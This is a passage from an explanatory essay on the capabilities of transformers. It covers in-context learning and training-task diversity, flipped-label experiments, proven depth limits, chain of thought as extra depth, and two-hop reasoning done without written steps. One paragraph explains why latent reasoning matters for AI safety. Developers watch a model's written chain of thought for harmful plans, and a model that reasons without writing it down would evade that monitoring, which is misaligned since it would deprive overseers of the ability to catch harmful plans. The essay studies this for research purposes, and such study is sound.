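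Nathan Labenz thought the study was fine as a narrow result but objected, in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *AI Discourse Deranged*, that the public had exaggerated one sentence of it. He argued that anyone with access to ChatGPT could see large models combine things that had probably never appeared together in their training data, such as the style of Shakespeare and the Chicago Bulls of the 1990s.

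Labenz was right that the general claim did not follow, but his poem does not show that size made the difference. The web contains many parodies and pastiches, so a model trained on it has seen many examples of a style combined with an unrelated subject. The toy model was trained only on lines and waves, never on combinations of the two, so training did not penalize it for handling sloping waves badly. The models did not generalize to new kinds of function, but *Can Transformer Models Generalize via In-Context Learning Beyond Pretraining Data?* (Yadlowsky, 2023), the workshop version of the paper, stresses that they coped well with new functions from the families they had trained on.

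A later experiment supports the lack-of-practice explanation. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) compared a model trained only on the basic functions with one also trained on a single pattern for combining them. Both did well on the basic functions, but the second did far better on combinations that neither had seen.

Noise in the training data may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. Labenz describes a rerun by Samuel Muller in which adding a little noise was enough for the model to fit the sloping waves. Yadlowsky and colleagues report in an appendix that they found similar results with noisy outputs, but they don't say which experiments they repeated. They also tried models with 0.2 and 1.2 million parameters and found that larger ones were generally better at choosing between the training families. Those comparisons used functions from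 those families, so they don't show whether a larger model would fit a sloping wave.

### Varying the number of training tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, turned the variety of the training data into a number they could set. Their tasks were all of one kind, linear regression, and went as follows:

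1. Draw M tasks at random. Each task is a list of eight hidden coefficients, w.
2. For each training sequence, pick one of the M tasks, draw up to 16 random inputs x, and compute the outputs as y = w·x plus some noise.
3. Train a transformer to predict each output from the pairs before it.
4. Test it on fresh examples of the M training tasks, and on new tasks with coefficients it has never encountered.
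5. Repeat with a different M.

In this setting, Raventós and colleagues could write down the best possible predictor for someone who knows only the M training tasks, and the best one for someone who expects any task at all. They compared the transformer's predictions with those of both predictors.

The predictor that knows only the training tasks works like a lookup. It scores every task on its list by how well the task explains the examples so far, then averages their coefficients by those scores:

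ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in most of the experiments. The predictor that expects any task is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line that pulls the coefficients slightly towards zero to allow for noise:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X holds the inputs so far, y the outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose each task has only one coefficient, a slope, and the training tasks have slopes of −1 and 2. A new task has a slope of 1, and the prompt gives the example x = 1, y = 1. A slope of 2 makes this example about 400 times as likely as a slope of −1 does, so the lookup predictor estimates 1.99. Ridge regression estimates 0.8. After a second example, x = 2, y = 2, the lookup predictor estimates 2.00 and ridge regression 0.95. More examples cannot help the lookup predictor, because no training task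 had a slope of 1.

Raventós and colleagues' main model had 8 layers and a width of 128, or about 1.6 million parameters by the rule of thumb for layers. With up to about 64 training tasks, it behaved like the lookup predictor, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions gradually became closer to those of ridge regression.

To test whether a sharp threshold lay behind this gradual change, the researchers kept the number of tasks fixed and trained on more sequences from each. With up to 16,384 tasks, the extra training made the model more like the lookup predictor. With 32,768 or more, it made the model more like ridge regression, and the model solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression does. The threshold therefore lies between those two numbers.

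This is odd, because the lookup predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. A model above the threshold therefore does slightly worse than it could on those tasks and, as a result, much better on new ones. Raventós and colleagues suggest that something in the training process itself favours the general solution.

### Larger models needed more tasks

In these experiments, a smaller model learned the general method from fewer training tasks than the main model needed. With 4 layers and a width of 64, its threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, about an eighth of the main model's. Making the small model deeper or wider raised its threshold, but widening the main model made no difference. The effect therefore seems to level off, and it can't safely be extrapolated to models with billions of parameters.

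Suppose two researchers each use 8,192 training tasks, one with the small model and the other with the main model. With long enough training, the small model should approach ridge regression and the main model should approach the lookup predictor. The first researcher would report that transformers learn new tasks from examples, and the second that they only recognise old ones. Their results would differ because the two models have different ratios of tasks to capacity. If they pooled their results, they might conclude that scale harms generalisation, when the larger model needed a more varied training set.

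When a model trained on few tasks fails, the cause may therefore be the small number of tasks, and enlarging the model without changing the data is a poor way to test this. Researchers did roughly that in the letter-transformation experiments, where they used larger models but kept the data narrow.

The threshold also roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, reaching about 65,000 tasks for 32 coefficients. That increase is modest compared with the growth in the range of possible tasks, which is exponential in the number of coefficients. Stronger weight decay, a training setting that pulls parameters towards zero, lowered the threshold but made the model's predictions worse.

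### What later work did to the threshold

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the basic shift from memorising to generalising "very robust" across several settings, including linear regression and a task about drawing balls from urns. The idea of a fixed threshold in the number of tasks has held up less well.

The result can also depend on how long the model is trained. Below the threshold, Raventós and colleagues' small models first moved towards ridge regression and later turned back towards the lookup predictor. The training time before this reversal grew roughly as the square root of the number of tasks. Above the threshold, Raventós and colleagues saw no reversal, even after quadrupling the training to two million steps. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) studies a different problem, in which documents come from a mixture of hidden topics.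 There, too, the general solution appears first when there are enough topics, but a specialised solution eventually replaces it. The general solution lasts longer when there are more topics. The two findings concern different tasks and may both be right, but they leave open whether a model that generalises after a given amount of training would still do so after ten times as much.

The measured variety of training data also depends on what is counted. Raventós and colleagues count individual functions. The model that failed on sloping waves trained on about a billion of these, far above any threshold they found, but the functions came from only two families, lines and waves. Training on them was enough for the model to fit lines and waves it had never seen, but did not help it fit sums of the two.

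*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) measures task diversity by how much of the task space the training covers, rather than by the number of tasks. Each task is a point on a sphere, and training draws tasks from a cap around one pole. Models trained on a small cap failed on tasks from the far side of the sphere. Once the cap extended to about 120 degrees from the pole, they also solved tasks near the opposite pole, and this angle stayed about the same regardless of the number of dimensions. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes another definition of diversity, based on the low-dimensional subspaces that the tasks occupy. Under this definition, enough diversity also allows a model to solve tasks that could not have appeared in training.

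Larger models can still have an advantage when the tasks get more varied. *CoT-ICL Lab* (Kothapalli, Firooz and Sanjabi, 2025) trained transformers with 4, 8 and 12 layers, up to 700 million parameters, on artificial tokens whose rules changed from prompt to prompt. The larger models adapted better as the rules became more varied. With 30 examples in the prompt and a large vocabulary, the four-layer model benefited little from written intermediate steps, while the deeper ones improved sharply. With 40 examples, the four-layer model performed about as well as the others, so someone who had stopped at 30 could reasonably have mistaken the gap for a limit of shallow models.

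### Flipped labels

The best-known evidence that size itself changes in-context learning comes from real language models. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts in which every positive review was labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive". The model then had to label a new review, either by following the examples or by relying on what the words had meant in its training data.

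Answers were scored against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score near zero, and one that ignored them would score as well as usual. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent. Each prompt contained 16 examples per label, and the results are averages over six tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and duplicate questions, with 100 test questions per task.

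The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, whose size was not public, fell from 90.3 per cent with correct labels in the prompt to 22.5 per cent with flipped ones. Accuracy in Google's PaLM family, which had models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, fell as low as 31 per cent. Small models' accuracy barely changed and often stayed above 50 per cent. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a label's meaning emerges with scale.

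The three PaLM models are the best evidence that larger models flip their predictions to match flipped labels in the prompt, because they had the same training data and procedure and differed only in size. The rest of the evidence is more mixed. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, but its accuracy fell to chance and not below it, so Wei and colleagues class it as a "small" model. That makes the claim partly circular, since a model that doesn't flip its predictions counts as small whatever its size.

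The same paper shows that training can cancel the effect of size. Google made Flan-PaLM by fine-tuning all three sizes of PaLM on tasks phrased as instructions. None of the Flan-PaLM models scored below random guessing with flipped labels, even at 540 billion parameters. Testing PaLM and Flan-PaLM at the same size, with the same pretraining, therefore leads to opposite conclusions about whether large models follow flipped labels.

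The fine-tuning helped when the labels were words such as "foo" and "bar", which have no old meaning to override. The 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM did nearly as well as the ordinary 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Size still mattered on some tasks. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored around chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion.

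Wei and colleagues also tested OpenAI's Codex models on a task close to the toy experiments, classifying lists of 16 numbers into two groups by a hidden linear rule. The largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 percentage points, and the others by no more than 9. A transformer with under two million parameters can do nearly optimal linear regression if it was trained only on that task. The comparison is loose, because Codex read the numbers as text and had to classify rather than predict a value, but the much smaller model's training suited its task better.

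### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2020 to 2022, and smaller models have since become much better. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that open LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) ran the test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that small models cannot flip their labels at all.

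His accuracies suggest something less absolute. The table puts one of his results beside the older ones.

| Model | Parameters | Examples in the prompt | Accuracy with all labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 32 | About 50% |
| PaLM, lowest score | Up to 540 billion | 32 | 31% |
| Flan-PaLM | 8 to 540 billion | 32 | No lower than about 50% |
| text-davinci-002 | Not public | 32 | 22.5% |
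| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, film reviews | 8 billion | 8 | 47.4% |

With correct labels, the Llama model scored 92.5 per cent on those reviews. With eight examples whose labels were flipped, it followed the false labels about half the time. GPT-3, which has more than twenty times the parameters, did the same with 32 examples. The tasks and prompts differ, so the match is only approximate. On another task, recognising duplicate questions, the Llama model mostly kept to the true labels and scored 71.6 per cent.

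Krishna Kumar's headline figure is a "semantic override rate" of zero. He counts a prediction as an override only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one. When there are two labels, the flipped label always differs from the true one, so no prediction can match both. A model of any size would therefore score zero, even if it followed every flipped example.

His prompts first tell the model to classify the sentiment of a review as positive or negative, then show examples that contradict that instruction. A model that answers correctly may therefore be following the instruction rather than failing to learn from the examples. This might also partly explain Flan-PaLM's behaviour, since its fine-tuning rewarded giving labels their ordinary meaning.

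Other work suggests there is no firm lower limit on size. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model it tested could learn flipped labels on text-understanding tasks. Some had only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, and several were not standard transformers. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also got a language model to flip its labels on financial news, though this took substantially more examples than getting it to adopt a persona. A test with eight examples may therefore be too short to show the change.

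Size probably helps a model follow examples that contradict its training, as the PaLM comparison indicates. But the size at which this happens has depended on the fine-tuning, the task and the number of examples, so a claim such as "models under 100 billion parameters cannot do this" would have turned out to be wrong.

### When "it has seen more" explains too much

The toy experiments suggest that a failure in a small model may not carry over to a large one, because the large model has seen far more kinds of task. I think this is often correct, but nobody knows how to count the tasks in thirty trillion tokens of web text. Raventós and colleagues say that it is unclear how to sort such a corpus into tasks and measure their diversity, and Yadlowsky and colleagues say much the same about task families. The measures that work for toy data, such as the number of coefficient lists or the angle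 of a cap on a sphere, have no obvious equivalent for a web page.

Variety in the training data is a testable explanation for a model's success or failure only if someone measures that variety. Otherwise, if a large model succeeds where the toy model failed, one can say its data was varied enough, and if it fails too, one can say its data was not, so no experiment could refute the explanation.

Labenz mentions a proposal to leave most academic virology out of the training data of general models, so that they cannot help anyone make a pathogen, and takes the Google DeepMind result as mild support for it. The proposal relies on the prediction that a model will not work out a missing field from the rest of its training data. Researchers could test this on a harmless subject by training two models of the same size, one with the subject in its training data and one without.

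Raventós and colleagues' method could also be used to test a text corpus without counting the tasks in it. They located the threshold by adding training sequences while keeping the variety fixed, then checking whether the model got better or worse at new tasks. A researcher could do something similar with text by training on more documents from the same sources in the same proportions, then testing on tasks invented afterwards. If performance on the invented tasks fell while performance on familiar ones rose, the corpus would be too narrow for a model of that size.

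## What shallow transformers cannot compute, and what more layers change

More varied training data helped many of the small models that had failed on letter chains and unfamiliar tasks, but it cannot overcome a limit on what a model's architecture can compute. Computer scientists have proved several such limits for transformers with very few layers, and most of them concern depth. Each layer is one round of computation, so a task whose second step depends on the result of the first generally needs a second layer. A one-layer transformer can compare each token with the rest of the sequence only once (*InfoFlow*, 2026), while a two-layer transformer can use the result of the first comparison to make a second.

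### One layer and two facts

Function composition means applying one function to the result of another, as in f(g(x)). Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied prompts with three parts:

1. sentences that define g, such as "the mother of John is Helen";
2. sentences that define f, such as "Helen is a doctor";
3. a question, such as "what is the profession of John's mother?"

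The model must produce the answer at the position of "John" in the question. With one layer, an attention head at that position can look up "John" and retrieve "Helen". To retrieve Helen's profession, it would have to look up "Helen", but that name is available at this position only after the layer has finished.

The layer could get around this by fetching a summary of everyone's profession and leaving the feed-forward block to pick out Helen's. Peng and colleagues proved that for long lists the summary does not fit. Their argument treats the layer as a conversation between three people:

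1. Faye has the list for f, Grace has the list for g, and Xavier has the name x. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but cannot talk to each other.
2. Grace sends "Helen", which is all Xavier needs from her.
3. Faye does not know that the question is about Helen, so her message has to work for anyone on her list. With n people and n possible values there are nⁿ possible lists, and telling them all apart takes n log₂ n bits.
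4. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two different lists produce the same message. If they differ in Helen's entry, Xavier cannot tell which answer is right.
5. An attention head outputs a sum of vectors divided by a sum of weights. Faye's tokens add d numbers to the first sum and one number to the second, so H heads with p-bit numbers carry only H(d + 1)p bits from her list.

A single layer therefore gets some questions wrong whenever:

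H × (d + 1) × p < n log₂ n

Here n is the domain size, H is the number of heads, p is the numerical precision in bits, and d is the number of values each head outputs. In the standard design, d is the width divided by H, so the left-hand side is roughly the width times p. The table applies the formula to one layer from each of three models, assuming 16-bit numbers.

| One layer with the dimensions of | Heads | Values per head | Bits available | Domain size at which errors become certain |
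|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four-layer toy model trained on letter strings | 4 | 8 | 576 | 89 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 64 | 12,480 | 1,218 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 128 | 128 | 264,192 | About 18,600 |

The bound thus applies to one layer of Llama's size only once the prompt lists about 37,000 facts. Below that number, the layer may still fail, but the theorem doesn't prove that it must. Just above the threshold, the proven minimum error rate is very low. It rises to about 18 per cent at twice the threshold and never exceeds a third, although the actual error rate could be higher.

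### Why the bound stops at one layer

Peng and colleagues call function composition "an inherent weakness of the Transformer architecture", a much broader claim than they proved. They acknowledge that their argument does not work for transformers with several layers, but they suspect that deeper models share the weakness and give examples of errors by large language models.

The argument fails with two layers because the second layer gives Xavier a second round. The first layer brings "Helen" to his position, and the second searches for "Helen". In the conversation, he can now tell Faye which entry he wants, and with 18,600 people she needs only about 15 bits to send it, instead of 264,000. Real prompts may need another layer to link each name to the fact about it, but all three models in the table have more than enough layers. How reliably trained models combine two facts in this way has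 to be measured.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) makes the gap between one and two layers more precise for depth-first search, which follows one branch of a graph to its end and then backs up to try another. The paper proves that on a dense graph with N points, one layer needs heads × width × precision to grow like N² just to choose the next point, while with two layers, growth like N log N is enough for the whole search. For 1,000 points, ignoring constants, that is a million bits compared with about ten thousand.

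According to *Indexing* (2026), the one-layer result for composition holds even without the original assumption of limited numerical precision, provided the number of parameters grows more slowly than any power of n. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) considers the simpler task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Whether one layer can do this depends partly on the processing after attention, so a one-layer limit does not always come from attention alone.

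### Following a chain by doubling

Many chains need far fewer layers than they have steps, because the model can work on all their parts at once. If every step needed its own layer, no current model could follow a chain of 1,000 steps. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, give the example of the string *baebcabebdea*. The final *a* links to the letter after the previous *a*, which is *b*. That *b* links to the letter after the previous *b*, which is *c*. The task is to follow k of these links.

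The solution first gives every position a pointer to the place one link back. In the next layer, each position copies the pointer stored at that place, so its pointer now spans two links. Further layers extend the span to four, eight and sixteen links. A chain of k links therefore takes ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (with the logarithm rounded down), using one head per layer and a width that does not grow with the chain. For example, 1,000 links take 11 layers.

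Transformers also learned this solution in training. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with 500,000 to 5 million parameters on strings of 100 letters and chains of up to 16 links. Four layers were enough for chains of 4 links, five layers for 8 and six layers for 16, and the attention patterns closely matched the doubling construction.

Growth is similar in graph search. Ma and Sojoudi built k-layer transformers that look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps when choosing a branch, so a three-layer model looks ahead 2 steps and a ten-layer model looks ahead 129.

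Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, ask how quickly depth must grow with the length of the input. One of their tasks is state tracking, in which the model reads a series of shuffles of five objects and reports the arrangement after each. A transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers (here rounding up) can do this for n shuffles, and can do any other task that needs only a fixed number of states. The formula gives 64 shuffles for 32 layers and 262,144 for 80. (The paper itself quotes 107 and 440,000, apparently because it leaves out the rounding.)

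They also trained models on 100 million such sequences, varying either depth or width, and recorded how far each stayed at least 95 per cent accurate. The best runs fit two formulas:

layers = 4.8 × log₂(length) − 15.8

length = 7.2 × log₂(width) − 41.7

In models of width 512, doubling the length a model can handle takes about five more layers. In models with six layers, doubling the width adds only about seven shuffles to that length.

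*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) points out that experiments on depth are often confounded because deeper models usually have more parameters too. These formulas allow a comparison at equal size. By the 12 × L × d² rule, a model with 24 layers and a width of 512 has 75 million parameters in its layers, and so does one with 6 layers and a width of 1,024. The fitted length is about 313 shuffles for the deep model and 30 for the wide one, so the difference comes from depth rather than parameter count.

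Merrill and Sabharwal's other main result is harder to apply to real models. They show that a transformer with 32 layers can decide whether two points are connected in any graph with up to 128 points, and that 80 layers are enough for graphs with up to 2.1 billion points, a limit they call "practically unbounded". But for a graph with n points, their construction adds n³ blank tokens to the prompt, which is about two million for the smaller graph and 10²⁸ for the larger. It also uses attention heads that can attend to later tokens, which ordinary language models lack. So 80 layers provide enough depth for the larger graph, but no model could run the construction at that size.

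### A lower bound for several layers

Doubling does not work for every chain. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, designed a task that blocks it and proved a limit for any fixed number of layers, without relying on an unproved conjecture. The prompt lists L functions in reverse order of application and ends with a query. Every function except the first applied takes both the previous result and a number that appears only in the query. Tokens in a standard language model can attend only to earlier tokens, so the model cannot use those numbers to combine functions before it reaches the query.

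L + 1 layers solve the task with a very small model. L layers fail whenever:

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

Here n is the length of the prompt. The exponent is 1/16 for one layer, 1/256 for two and 1/65,536 for four. For the toy model, H × d × p is 4 × 8 × 16 = 512. The four-layer bound therefore takes effect only when the prompt exceeds 2^589,824 tokens, a number with nearly 178,000 digits. For a 126-layer model, the required prompt length is vastly larger.

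So the theorem places no practical limit on either model, but it shows that one more layer can do what would otherwise require a model whose size grows as a power of the prompt length. The limit also depends on tokens being unable to attend to later tokens, since a transformer whose tokens can attend in both directions solves the task in about log L layers.

### Written steps as extra depth

A chain of thought lets a shallow model do more sequential computation without adding layers. A one-layer model asked for the profession of John's mother can write "Helen", then process that word as a new token and use its attention heads to find Helen's profession. Ten written steps in a four-layer model allow up to 40 layers of computation in sequence. However, only the written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first, so the result of each step has to fit into what the model writes.

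Chen and colleagues proved that writing intermediate steps can make up for missing layers. A small one-layer model that writes L steps can solve the composition task that an L-layer model cannot solve without written steps. For chains that doubling can shorten, though, writing steps is much slower than using more layers. Sanford and colleagues showed that a one-layer model needs at least k written steps to follow k links, unless its size grows with the prompt. Following 1,000 links therefore takes at least 1,000 written steps, compared with 11 layers.

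Peng and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of written steps needed to apply a function many times in a row, proportional to √(n / Hdp). With the constants from their proof, the bound for a layer of Llama's size stays below one step until the domain has about 2.6 billion entries. These results all concern a single layer. Frontier models combine many layers with long chains of thought, and Sanford and colleagues left the comparison for deeper models open.

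### What the conditional bounds assume

The limits from counting bits are theorems with no further assumptions. Several other limits hold only if an unproved conjecture is true.

| Result | Conjecture | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sanford and colleagues: following k links takes on the order of log k layers, unless the model is very wide | One-versus-two-cycle conjecture | Computers with limited memory, working in parallel, need about log N rounds of messages to tell one ring of N points from two rings of half the size |
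| Peng and colleagues: a fixed number of layers cannot decide, for every size of problem, whether a chain of legal steps leads from start to goal | L ≠ NL | When memory is very small, the ability to guess correctly adds power |
| Merrill and Sabharwal: a fixed number of layers cannot track state over inputs of any length | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | Circuits of fixed depth, even with gates that count, cannot do everything that slowly deepening circuits of simple gates can |
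| Merrill and Sabharwal: even depth that grows like log n cannot evaluate every logic circuit | NC ≠ P | Some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions gain little from parallel work |

Conjectures of this kind became less secure in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in its number of variables. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI released a faster algorithm that refutes both the hypothesis and its strong form. Bill Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the same blog, reports that Anthropic refuted two more conjectures, one about finding three numbers that sum to zero and one about shortest paths.

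None of the results in the table depends on these conjectures, which concern running time. The conjectures in the table concern memory, parallel rounds and circuit depth, and a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not refute any of them. An earlier proof that one layer cannot find three numbers summing to zero (modulo a large number) also still holds, because it counts bits, not running time. But Gasarch had also called the Exponential Time Hypothesis "widely believed", and the conjectures in the table rest on much the same kind of confidence. I would trust the bit-counting proofs more than the results that depend on conjectures.

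For frontier models, a bigger problem is that the fixed-depth results concern inputs that grow without limit. A model can be too shallow for those inputs and still be deep enough for any prompt it will receive. The base-2 logarithm of a million-token prompt's length is only about 20, and Llama has 126 layers. If the state-tracking formula held at larger sizes, the 61 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be enough for about 65,000 shuffles. That estimate goes far beyond the longest tested length, 1,024, and assumes training on that one task.

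### Training small transformers to search

A proof that a model has enough layers for a task does not show that training will find the right parameters. Saparov and colleagues studied this with graph search in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024). Each problem listed the one-way connections between numbered points, followed by a start and a goal. The model had to name the next point on a path to the goal. Choosing the next step in a simple logical proof is an equivalent task. A problem's lookahead is the number of steps the model has to search before it can tell which branch is right.

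The first models had six layers, one attention head per layer and a hidden dimension of 16, and they were trained on 883 million generated problems with up to 41 points. Ordinary random graphs rarely require a long lookahead, and a model trained on them did badly even at a lookahead of five. Saparov and colleagues then generated graphs that made every lookahead up to 20 equally common and removed shortcuts. A model trained on these graphs was almost perfect, and inside it they found a version of doubling in which each point's vector stored the points reachable from it and successive layers merged these sets.

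Larger graphs were much harder to learn. The researchers trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size, with 236 million problems per run. As the maximum size increased, the share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero. They then kept the graphs at 31 points and made the models wider. Wider models reached a plateau sooner, but width had no visible effect on how much more training they needed to get from the plateau to a solution.

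Writing out a depth-first search made the task easier, but the models still struggled on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues concluded that "increasing model scale will not lead to robust search abilities", although they allowed that *much* larger models might be different.

A lack of layers cannot explain these failures. At the same graph size, training found a solution from some starting points but not others, so the architecture could represent one. Eight layers are also enough to cover far more than 20 steps if each layer doubles the number covered. The obstacle was training, so the depth bounds do not support the prediction about larger models.

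The evidence for that prediction is fairly thin. The size experiment varied width, used one graph size and had four runs per model size, on a task where results varied greatly between runs. Whether larger models did better also depended on whether learning was measured by examples or by computation. In the depth-first version, larger models learned from fewer examples, but each example required more computation, so they had no advantage for the same amount of computation.

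Changing a model's training can matter more than changing its size. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle graphs whose points lie up to 3^L steps apart. Models trained on graphs within that range learned the exact method, while models trained on graphs beyond it learned to rely on how many connections each point had. Training on graphs beyond the range cannot fully explain the search failures, since those graphs were already within the models' reach. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from a suitable set of examples and apply it to new graphs. Their proof assumes an idealised form of training and a width that grows with the graph.

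Saparov and colleagues also predicted that future transformers would not solve the graph search task with standard training. Two years later, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic found the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and finding a proof is a demanding kind of search. This is strong evidence that large models have no general inability to search, but weaker evidence against the prediction, because those models were trained very differently and could write out long reasoning. The graph task measured search within a single pass through a model's layers, which these models may still do unreliably.

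## Combining two facts without writing out the steps

The shortest chain of reasoning combines two facts. For example, to name the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, a language model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Each lookup is called a hop, and the 86 that connects them is called the bridge. The task is easy for a model that can write "86" first. In latent two-hop reasoning, the model answers "radon" immediately, without writing any steps.

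Results on combining two facts without writing out the steps seem contradictory. A transformer with about 57 million parameters in its layers has reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy, while models more than a hundred times larger have scored no better than chance. The largest commercial models fall in between.

Unlike the single layer in Peng and colleagues' proof, a model with dozens of layers has room for two lookups, but they must happen in the right order. Suppose a model retrieves Tesla's age at death, 86, in layer 20 but stores the fact about element 86 in layer 10. It gets the number too late to use it in layer 10. Writing "86" solves this because the model then processes the new token from the first layer.

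Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that if facts were spread evenly across the layers, they would be in the right order about half the time. If order were the only problem, accuracy should be about 50 per cent, or higher if the model stores some facts more than once. The question interests them because of AI safety: developers can watch for harmful plans by reading a model's chain of thought, and this is more reliable if the model cannot do much reasoning without writing it down.

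### A small transformer that learned very late

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 8 layers and a width of 768 on 40,000 random facts, 20 for each of 2,000 invented entities. The researchers combined 95 per cent of the facts into two-hop questions and put about 274,000 of these questions in the training data, roughly seven for each individual fact. The model saw the other 5 per cent of the facts only on their own.

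After 14,000 training steps, the model had memorised nearly all its training data but had answered at most 9.2 per cent of new two-hop questions correctly. Wang and colleagues kept training it for about 50 times as long, and accuracy rose to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call this late shift from memorising to generalising "grokking". But on questions that combined the set-aside facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after two million steps.

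To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's internal values at one point with values from a different question and checked whether the answer changed. They found that the lower layers retrieved the first fact and identified the bridge by layer 5, and the layers above then looked up the second fact. The upper layers need their own copy of that fact because the computation has already passed the copy in the lower layers. Training doesn't lead the model to store this second copy if the fact never serves as a second hop. With the set-aside facts, the model still found the correct bridge, but its upper layers didn't contain the second fact.

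The same analysis suggests why the general method eventually replaced memorisation. Memorising everything means storing 40,000 single facts and 274,000 combinations. The general method needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items, and training with weight decay favours the solution that stores less. More combinations per fact should therefore speed up the change, and they did. With 18 combinations for every fact, the model reached 96.7 per cent accuracy on new questions before it had finished memorising. Adding more entities at the same ratio did not have this effect. Larger models learned in fewer steps but, like the smaller one, failed on the set-aside facts.

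Wang and colleagues also trained the same kind of model to compare two entities, such as which of two people is younger. This also takes two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so the lower layers can do both at once and one copy of each fact is enough. The model learned to compare entities even when it had never used the facts about them in a comparison.

### Why the second fact causes the trouble

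In the original test of set-aside facts, the model had never used either fact in a two-hop question during training. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a model of the same depth and width to test questions in which only one of the two facts was new in this way. The model eventually improved when the new fact came first, but kept failing when it came second.

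Zhang and colleagues trace this to the upper layers, which do not learn to look anything up from practice on single facts. When the model answers a one-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on. The researchers checked this by using a linear formula to predict the model's final internal values from those at layer 5. The formula worked almost perfectly for one-hop questions and much less well for two-hop ones.

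They fixed this by looping the model, running the same four layers twice instead of using eight different ones. The second pass can then use facts that the model learned in training for use in the first pass. The looped model did well on every combination of familiar and unfamiliar hops, with half as many parameters in its layers. Wang and colleagues had also found that sharing parameters between layers helped. So the small models failed more because of their design than their size.

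### Newly taught facts in larger models

Balesni and colleagues studied the question in Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. They fine-tuned each model on invented facts in ordinary English, for example that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the model to name the city where Russ's spouse was born. Because the people were fictional, the model could not have memorised the answer from the web.

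The training data covered 693 such pairs of facts, with 30 phrasings of each question. For 450 pairs, the models also saw the two-hop question and its answer. For the other 243, they saw only the single facts. All four models learned the single facts and did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but scored at chance when they couldn't. In Llama and Qwen, where the researchers could measure it, the loss on the correct city was about the same as on a random one.

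This looks like the toy result at a much larger scale, because here too the held-out facts had never appeared in a combination. But Wang and colleagues' data had about seven combinations per fact, while this experiment had one for every two facts, even among the 450 pairs. With so few combinations, their small model might also have failed on new questions, so this experiment does not show that larger models share the toy model's mechanism.

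Balesni and colleagues also tested the explanation based on layer order. They trained Llama's early layers on the first facts and its middle layers on the second facts to put them in the right order, but two-hop accuracy did not improve. Rewarding the model for representing the bridge inside one of its layers did not help either. Zhang and colleagues' later finding offers a possible reason, which is that storing a fact in a late layer may be useless if that layer has learned it only from one-hop questions.

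The models did better in a mixed setup, where one fact was new and the other was real. For instance, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that language. Llama answered about 20 per cent of such questions correctly without writing out the steps. It recalled the new facts more than 99 per cent of the time and the real ones about 65 per cent, so it probably had both facts for around 64 per cent of the questions. It therefore combined them in roughly three out of ten of those cases.

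Balesni and colleagues found this success surprising, but it fits the toy experiments well. In all of these data sets the new fact came first and the long-known fact second, the order that worked for Zhang and colleagues' small model. During pretraining on web text, the model probably used facts about Scala in many contexts, including as the second step in a longer chain of reasoning. Researchers could test this explanation by putting the known fact first and the newly taught one second, which should make the model do much worse.

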